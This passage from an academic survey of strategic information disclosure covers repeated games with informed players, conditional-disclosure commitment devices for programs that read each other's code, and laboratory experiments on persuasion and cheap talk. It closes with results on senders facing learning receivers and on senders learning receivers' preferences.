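Pahl studies an informed player in two zero-sum games, each against a different uninformed opponent, where everyone sees all the actions. One of his examples combines the warehouse and betting games from the section on opposed interests, with the same state in both and a prior of 1/2. Played separately, the games are worth 1/4 and 1 to the sender in the long run. But the sender's usual strategy in the betting game moves the belief to either 1/4 or 3/4. The police in the warehouse game see the same actions and update too, which lowers the sender's payoff there to 3/16. The total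 falls from 1.25 to 1.1875.

The sender can still get 1.25 in equilibrium by playing the betting game differently. It plays Top in every period, whatever the state, while its opponent alternates between Right and Middle. The sender earns 2 and 0 in turn in state a, and −2 and 4 in state b. The average is 1 in both states, and the sender's play reveals nothing about the state. The opponent keeps alternating because, if it deviated, the sender would return to its usual strategy, which also earns 1. The sender can also hide the state in the warehouse game and earn 1/4 there.

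Pahl proves that if each game has an equilibrium in which the sender reveals nothing, the sender's equilibrium payoffs in the combined game include every value in the range, here from 1.1875 to 1.25. The top of the range depends on a threat that the sender might not want to carry out, because its usual strategy in the betting game would inform the police. Pahl's definition of equilibrium does not require such threats to be credible.

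In other games the sender cannot avoid the loss. Suppose the sender plays, instead of the betting game, a game in which it earns 1 when its row matches the state and loses 1 when it doesn't, whatever its opponent does. Played separately, this matching game is worth 1 to the sender and the warehouse game is worth 1/4. To earn 1 from the matching game, the sender has to reveal the state to everyone, and the police then hold it to 0 in the warehouse game. Pahl shows that every equilibrium of the combined game gives the sender 1.

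In one-shot persuasion, the machine seller loses 0.25 when it has to speak publicly, and no equilibrium restores it. If each receiver's interests are completely opposed to the sender's, the sender stays silent with both and loses nothing. In the repeated game, the sender can lose even when interests are completely opposed, but the players' long-run strategies can sometimes remove the loss.

### Exchanging secrets without a contract

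When both players have private information, each may want to learn the other's before revealing its own, as in zero-sum games of this kind. If their interests overlap, they can trade information gradually. In *Strategic Information Exchange* (2010), a player reveals information by taking an action that lowers its current payoff, and the other player's later disclosures make up for the loss. The exchange has to be open-ended, because a player who expected no further information would stop revealing its own.

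With more than two players, it may be unclear who has lied. Hörner, Lovo and Tomala (2009), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Games with Incomplete Information*, look for equilibria in which each player's strategy is best whatever the others know. Besides the usual conditions on incentives and punishments, these equilibria need one for cases where the players can't tell who deviated. If three players know the state and one misreports it, the other two reports expose the lie, but if only two know it, the players can't tell which of two conflicting reports is false. For some information structures, no equilibrium of this kind exists.

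### Disclosing only if the others do

The trade association solved the firms' dilemma by making each disclosure conditional on the other. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows how much players could achieve if they could set such conditions themselves, without a third party to enforce them.

They illustrate the problem with two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 2 would win a war with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory's value by fighting. Country 1 thinks country 2 is strong with probability 0.2. A strong country 2 accepts a share of at least 0.6, and a weak one accepts at least 0.2. Country 1 does best to offer 0.2, which gives it 0.68 on average, compared with 0.4 if it offers 0.6. The countries therefore fight whenever country 2 is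 strong.

Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. If country 2 is strong, it therefore keeps them out, because admitting them would get it an offer of only 0.6, which is no better than war, and it would then suffer the attack.

Now suppose country 2 can admit inspectors only if country 1 has committed not to attack the weak point, and to offer 0.7 to a strong country and 0.2 to a weak one. Country 1's average payoff rises to 0.7, a strong country 2 gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and a weak one still gets 0.2. Country 1 could not base this offer on country 2's word alone, because a weak country would also say it was strong.

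In DiGiovanni and Clifton's general model, each player learns its type and then submits a device. The device takes the other players' devices as input and determines which players learn its owner's type and what action to take. They prove that a set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions.

- Some plan of action, which may depend on everyone's types, produces these payoffs.
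- Each player, whatever its type, gets at least as much as it could secure if the others shared their types among themselves, hid them from that player, and did their best to hold its payoff down.

The proof that such payoffs are possible is short.

1. The players choose a plan that meets both conditions, and each submits the device designed for it.
2. Each device discloses its owner's type to every player whose device is the right one. If all the devices are right, everyone knows all the types and follows the plan.
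3. If one player submits a different device, the others tell each other their types but not the deviator, and then punish it.
4. By the second condition, the deviator gets no more than it would have got from the plan.

Each device checks which devices the other players have submitted, not what those devices will decide, so the players don't end up waiting for one another. The devices hide the other players' types from a deviator because it may be harder to punish if it knows them. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that devices in earlier work by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes disclosed unconditionally, and so supported fewer outcomes.

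The theorem has no incentive compatibility condition because players can prove their types, so a weak country cannot pass as strong. In a 2013 theorem by Forges, players could make conditional commitments but could not prove their types, so every plan had to give each type a reason to report honestly. Without that requirement, players can reach any efficient outcome that meets the second condition, including some that no incentive-compatible plan could produce. Efficiency here counts only the players' payoffs. Competing firms with such devices could bind each other to restrict output, at their customers' expense.

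These results require verifiable types, binding devices that the other players can read, and, if the plan involves randomizing, a random signal that all the players can see. The threat of punishment keeps every type in the agreement, so players can submit their devices after learning their types, unlike the firm that committed before learning its cost.

DiGiovanni and Clifton have computer agents in mind, since programs could read each other's source code. Earlier work on such programs dealt with games without private information. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would reject a partner whose code differed only trivially. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore design a program that simulates the other programs and discloses its type if they would disclose theirs and follow the plan.

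Programs that simulate each other could run forever, so each one cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. A shared random signal makes them all do so at the same point, which ends the chain of simulations. A player who deviates can exploit this slightly, gaining at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2% of it when ε is 0.01.

An agent's source code may contain the information it wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information in a separate module, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything it shouldn't. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton also recognize the compatibility problem,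 and add that agents may fail to cooperate if each insists on a different efficient plan that it considers fair. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites later work by Lin and colleagues that treats the choice of signaling rules as a bargaining problem between the agents.

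## How people and learning algorithms respond to signaling rules

The calculations so far assume that receivers know the signaling rule, update their beliefs by Bayes' formula and choose their best action, and that senders find the rule that serves them best. Laboratory experiments test these assumptions on people who are paid based on how well they play. Separate theoretical work covers receivers and senders that start out knowing less and learn over time.

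### Using and hiding information when interests are opposed

Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, had pairs of subjects at the University of Strasbourg play versions of the road, warehouse and betting games. They multiplied the warehouse payoffs by 10 and rescaled the betting game so that nobody could lose money. They also changed the road game so that the opponent could benefit from learning the state, although the informed player still did best to use their information fully.

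Each pair stayed together for 20 games, four at each length from one to five periods, and learned the state and their payoffs after every game. The road game had 12 pairs, the warehouse game 33 and the betting game 11. Another 23 pairs played the warehouse game with neither player informed. The table shows the informed player's average payoff per period, with the theoretical value in parentheses.

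| Periods | Road | Warehouse | Betting | Warehouse, nobody informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.71 (5.00) | 4.62 (5.00) | 5.52 (6.00) | 2.19 (2.50) |
| 2 | 4.65 (4.50) | 3.14 (3.75) | 5.22 (4.50) | 2.50 (2.50) |
| 3 | 4.40 (4.33) | 3.53 (3.33) | 4.45 (4.50) | 2.85 (2.50) |
| 4 | 4.36 (4.25) | 3.09 (3.21) | 4.60 (4.50) | 2.47 (2.50) |
| 5 | 4.21 (4.20) | 2.65 (3.07) | 4.75 (4.50) | 2.10 (2.50) |

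Earlier experiments by Nick Feltovich on a two-period warehouse game found that informed players used their information too much. This raised the possibility that in longer games they would do worse than if they had known nothing. A gang that raids the full warehouse every night for five nights averages only 1 against alert police. But Jacquemet and Koessler's informed subjects averaged 2.65, more than the 2.10 that uninformed subjects earned.

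Subjects did overuse their information, however. In theory, the gang should raid the full warehouse about half the time until the last night. In the five-night game, subjects raided it 58%, 71%, 74% and 85% of the time on the first four nights and 98% on the last. In the two-night game, they raided it 89% of the time on the first night. They hid their information more when more nights remained, as the theory recommends, but never enough. In the road game, where the best strategy was to use the information, they used it at least 94% of the time in every period. In betting games of three or more periods, they matched the state between 66% and 89% of the time before the last period, where theory predicts 75%.

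The police mostly responded sensibly to the raids they saw. When every past raid had been on the same warehouse, that warehouse was the full one in 741 of 900 cases, so the police had good reason to guard it. They earned an average of 8.5 out of 10 when it was the full one and 3.8 when it was not. But they may not have fully exploited the gang's habits. A gang that raids the full warehouse 89% of the time on the first of two nights should average about 2.8 against police who know this. The subjects playing the gang averaged 3.14, although a difference of this size could be due to chance.

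The betting game gives clearer evidence that receivers made a strategic mistake. In the last period the sender has no reason to hide the state, so the receiver should bet on the state that past moves suggest. Yet receivers chose Right between 34% and 39% of the time, although that column loses whenever the sender matches the state. They played the last period much like the middle ones, as if they did not expect the sender to stop hiding the state.

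The close match in average payoffs is weaker evidence than it looks. The road and betting games each had only one session, and tests on 11 or 12 pairs can easily miss a real difference. The journal version of *Using or Hiding Private Information?* makes the more cautious claim that payoffs do not always equal the predicted values, but that information never hurts the player who has it and becomes less valuable as the game gets longer.

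### Varying the sender's power to commit

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested persuasion with the same probabilities as the machine seller example. An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones, and the computer draws one. The receiver earns $2 for guessing its color correctly, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. A sender with full commitment should therefore always say "red" when the ball is red and say it half the time when the ball is blue.

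The sender first announces a rule by moving sliders on a screen, then sees the ball and may secretly revise what to say. The computer uses the announced rule with probability 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the version of the experiment, and the revision otherwise. The sender can lie in half of the versions and can only tell the truth or send a blank message in the other half. The 2019 working paper by Fréchette and colleagues reports results for 384 New York University students. Each student played 25 rounds in a fixed role, with random rematching between rounds, and the analysis uses the last ten.

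Fréchette and colleagues separated the sender's choices from the receiver's mistakes by calculating how a Bayesian receiver would have guessed and measuring the correlation between that guess and the ball's color. The correlation is 1 if the sender reveals everything, 0 if its messages never change the guess, and 0.5 under its best rule with full commitment.

| Chance that the announced rule applies | Can lie: predicted | Can lie: observed | Cannot lie: predicted | Cannot lie: observed |
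|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment changes behavior in the predicted directions. Senders who can lie become more informative because they can commit to some honesty, but senders who cannot lie become less informative because they can commit to withholding good news, so that a blank message no longer reveals a blue ball. The same senders also behaved differently before and after seeing the ball. In the 80% version with lying, their announced rules had a correlation of 0.43 and their revised ones only 0.02.

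Receivers understood that an announcement means little if the sender can probably go back on it. When the announced rule was sure to apply, receivers in the versions with lying were 40 percentage points more likely to guess red if the rule implied a belief above 1/2 than if it implied a lower one. The difference was only 6 points when the rule had a 20% chance of applying.

Their updating was far from perfect, though. Most receivers guessed red once the evidence passed some threshold, but the threshold varied from person to person. With full commitment and lying, the correlation between the ball and their actual guesses was 0.22, compared with 0.34 for Bayesian guesses based on the same messages. A sender facing these receivers should have been more honest than theory recommends, because some of them needed more convincing than a belief of exactly 1/2. The sender's best rule had a correlation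 of 0.60. It said "red" for about 37% of blue balls and produced a belief of about 0.57 instead of 0.5.

The largest departure from the theory is in the last row of the table. With full commitment, the sender's ability to lie should make no difference, but the observed correlations are 0.34 and 0.77. Receivers' mistakes do not explain this gap, because the measure already leaves them out. Senders who responded optimally to the actual receivers would have produced correlations of 0.60 and 0.75, a gap only about a third as large.

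Fréchette and colleagues attribute most of the gap to "commitment blindness", in which some senders choose their binding rule as if they could still change it. Such a sender says "red" whatever the ball if lying is possible, which conveys nothing, and reveals every red ball if it is not, which conveys everything. In the 80% versions, where the same sender's announced and revised choices can be compared, about 30% of strategies fit this description when lying was possible and 33% when it was not. A dislike of lying would not produce the gap, because it would make senders who can lie more informative than predicted, and they were less informative.

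A statistical model with these groups of senders and some random error reproduces 70% to 80% of the gap. Fréchette and colleagues took the groups from each version's own data, so the fit shows that differences among senders can account for the gap but doesn't explain why senders differ. The interface may also matter. When an experiment by Quyen Nguyen offered senders a short menu of ready-made rules, a large share chose optimally given how receivers behaved. It seems to be harder to find a good rule among all possible ones than to recognize one on a menu.

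### Repeated advice without commitment

In theory, repetition can partly make up for a sender's lack of commitment. Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, found that people often fail to benefit from repetition. In each round of their experiment, an investment is good or bad with equal probability. The sender knows which and says "invest" or "don't". The receiver then invests fully, partially or not at all. After each round, the game continues with probability 3/4.

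| Receiver's choice | Sender's payoff | Receiver's payoff, good investment | Receiver's payoff, bad investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Partial | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A receiver that learns nothing should invest partially, which gives the sender 1/3 and the receiver 2/3. If the sender is honest and the receiver invests only in good projects, the sender averages 1/2. This arrangement is not stable, because the sender gains 1 immediately by lying about a bad project. If the receiver ignores the sender from then on, the sender loses 1/6 per round over an expected three further rounds, or only 1/2 in total.

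Honesty is sustainable if the receiver shares the gains by investing partially in projects that the sender admits are bad. The sender then averages 2/3. A lie raises the sender's payoff by only 2/3 but lowers it by 1/3 in each later round, and these losses total 1. The receiver averages 5/6, so both do better than they would without information.

Subjects played fifteen of these repeated games in sessions of 14 or 16 people. Wilson and Vespa's online appendix gives the following averages over the last eight games.

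| Version | Honest about bad investments | Full investment after "invest" | Partial investment after "don't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner throughout a game | 26% | 25% | 39% |
| Receiver also sees the sender's whole rule after each round | 32% | 30% | 38% |
| Players can transfer money | 57% | 47% | 12% |
| Players can chat before the game | 80% | 83% | 73% |

Without transfers or chat, most senders lied and most receivers ignored them. Senders who kept the same partner were slightly more honest than senders who met a new one each round, but the difference was not statistically significant.

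On the whole, receivers noticed how honest senders were and acted accordingly, so updating was not the main problem. A receiver should invest fully only if it thinks the investment has at least a 2/3 chance of being good. Given how often senders lied, the chance after an "invest" message was 57% in the basic version, and 69% of receivers correctly chose partial investment. With chat, the chance was 83%, and 83% of receivers invested fully.

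Showing receivers the rule did not help much either. In the second version, the sender chose a message for each state before the computer drew the state, and the receiver saw both choices at the end of the round. This let an honest sender prove its honesty even after a good investment, but honesty rose by only six percentage points. This is a weaker test of transparency than in persuasion theory, where the receiver sees the rule before acting.

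Wilson and Vespa conclude that subjects failed to coordinate on how to share the gains. Receivers tended not to invest after hearing "don't", so senders had no reason to say it. About three quarters of the chats mentioned the arrangement in which the receiver rewards honesty about bad investments, and in a regression, mentioning it was associated with an increase of about 50 percentage points in the chance of a fully efficient game. Only 7% of those chats clearly mentioned punishment. Because subjects chose what to discuss, the proposal itself may not have caused the improvement, but the higher efficiency with chat shows that subjects could sustain honest advice once they had talked.

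### Receivers that learn from experience

A receiver can respond well to a signaling rule by tracking how well each action has done after each message. It doesn't need to know the rule or the prior, or calculate any posterior. Like the approachability strategy, this method uses a record of payoffs instead of beliefs.

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, study how much a sender can earn from such a receiver over T periods. The state is new each period, and the sender commits to nothing. They measure the receiver's performance by its regret, which compares what it earned with what it would have earned from the best fixed response to each message:

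regret = max_d E[Σₜ (g_R(kₜ, d(sₜ)) − g_R(kₜ, aₜ))],

where g_R is the receiver's payoff and d assigns one action to each message. A no-regret learner keeps this total growing more slowly than T, whatever the sender does, so its average regret goes to zero. Lin and Chen build such a learner by running a standard learning algorithm separately for each message. With n actions and m messages, its regret is at most of order √(nmT).

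Suppose the machine seller faces a buyer of this kind, who now finds out how each purchase turns out. The prior probability of a good machine is 1/3, and the commitment payoff is 2/3. The seller uses one fixed rule, under which a recommended machine is good with probability 1/2 + ε, slightly more than the buyer needs.

1. The seller recommends a machine with probability (1/3)/(1/2 + ε), which is at least 2/3 − 4ε/3.
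2. Whenever the buyer refuses a recommended machine, it gives up 2ε on average. If its average regret is δ, it can do this in at most a share δ/(2ε) of all weeks.
3. The seller therefore falls short of 2/3 by at most 4ε/3 + δ/(2ε). This is smallest when ε = √(3δ/8), which makes it about 1.63√δ.

If δ is 0.01, the seller is guaranteed about 0.50, and if δ is 0.0001, it is guaranteed about 0.65. Lin and Chen prove that a sender can always get within order √δ of its commitment payoff in this way. The sender needs to know how large the learner's regret can be, but not which algorithm the learner uses. They also show that in some problems no strategy guarantees the sender more. Average regret over T periods typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so the shortfall shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), and halving it takes sixteen times as many periods.

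The sender gets this payoff without any commitment. Strategic buyers who read perfect reviews would limit the seller's payoff to 1/3 in the repeated game, but a learner averages good and bad recommendations together, much as the review aggregator does.

### When a sender can exploit a learner

A sender that changes its rule over time may get more than the commitment payoff. Suppose the buyer can take one or two machines each week. The first is worth 1 if good and −1 if bad, and the second is worth 1 if good and −4 if bad. The buyer then wants one machine when its belief is between 0.5 and 0.8, and two when it is higher. The seller earns 1 from the first machine and 0.5 from the second, so its commitment payoff is still 2/3 a week, or 600 over 900 weeks.

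For each message, this buyer chooses the action that would have paid best so far when that message was sent. The seller is honest for 600 weeks and then starts to lie. The result below leaves out chance variation and the first few trials of each message.

| Weeks | Quality | Message | Buyer takes | Seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–600 | 200 good | "Excellent" | 2 | 300 |
| 1–600 | 400 bad | "No comment" | 0 | 0 |
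| 601–900 | First 50 bad | "Excellent" | 2 | 75 |
| 601–900 | Next 150 bad | "Excellent" | 1 | 150 |
| 601–900 | 100 good | "Superb" | 2 | 150 |

The seller earns 675. After 50 lies, the record for "excellent" is still 80% good, and after 200 it is 50% good. The buyer reduces its purchases only as the record declines, although every recent "excellent" machine has been bad.

The buyer has no regret by the definition above. Its purchases after "excellent" gained 400 and lost 400, and no fixed response to that message would have earned more than 0. But on 150 occasions it bought a single "excellent" machine, and all 150 were bad. Buying nothing on those occasions would have saved it 150.

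A no-swap-regret learner avoids such patterns. It also compares its payoff with what it would have earned if it had replaced each action it took after each message with another one. Lin and Chen prove that a sender facing this learner can beat its commitment payoff by at most an amount of order δ, where δ is now average swap regret. This holds even if the sender knows the algorithm and adjusts its rule every period.

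The proof treats each pair of message and action as one message from a single rule that covers the whole game. The beliefs after these combined messages still average to the prior, so the sender could have committed to that rule. Because the receiver has low swap regret, its actions are nearly best responses to that rule. The sender therefore gets little more than it could have got by committing, so a fixed rule is close to the best it can do against such a learner in the long run.

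Learners that nearly always take the action with the best past average are called mean-based. They can have no regret and still have high swap regret, and Lin and Chen prove that in some problems a sender facing them can do significantly better than its commitment payoff. The sender cannot do so with the original buyer, who takes at most one machine. Suppose the buyer purchases in a share B of weeks and gets a good machine in a share g of all weeks. Never buying would have earned it B − 2g more per week, and this difference cannot exceed the buyer's average regret. Since g is at most 1/3, B can exceed 2/3 by no more than that regret.

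The protection from low swap regret also depends on the receiver having no private information. Lin and Chen cite work by Yishay Mansour and colleagues on a related class of games, in which a player can exploit even a no-swap-regret learner that has private information.

### Senders that learn about their receivers

A sender may also have to learn, for instance because it does not know what its receivers want. In *Learning How to Strategically Disclose Information* (Velicheti, Bastopcu and colleagues, 2024), the sender commits to a rule each round and then meets a new receiver, who knows the rule and responds optimally. An adversary chooses the receivers' preferences. The sender's regret is its total cost minus that of the best fixed rule in hindsight.

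To make the problem manageable, Velicheti and colleagues assume that the state follows a normal distribution and that costs are squares of linear expressions. Consider a state k with mean 0 and variance 1. The sender wants the receiver's action to equal k, but the receiver chooses c times its estimate of k. If the rule lets the receiver learn a share h of the variance, the sender's expected cost is

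1 + (c² − 2c)h.

Revealing more lowers the sender's cost when the receiver has c = 1 and wants what the sender wants, but raises it when the receiver has c = 3 and overreacts. The sender doesn't know which type of receiver it will meet next, but after each round it can move h slightly in the direction that would have lowered its last cost, keeping h between 0 and 1. With several dimensions, the sender adjusts a matrix instead of h.

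If the sender learns each receiver's preferences after the round, its regret over T rounds is of order √T. Regret falls to order log T if the sender also incurs a cost for revealing more, because the total cost then curves upward around a single best rule, and the sender can settle on it. Ignoring constants, regret over 10,000 rounds is about 0.01 per round in the first case and 0.001 in the second. The constants may be large, however, because the curvature the proof guarantees shrinks with the cube of the number of dimensions. Velicheti and colleagues also show that average regret goes to zero if the sender observes only its own cost.

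These shortcuts depend on the normal distribution and on how the costs are specified. For finite sets of states and receiver types, earlier work cited by Velicheti and colleagues also found ways to learn with low regret. But it showed that the computation cannot always stay manageable as the number of states grows, unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false.
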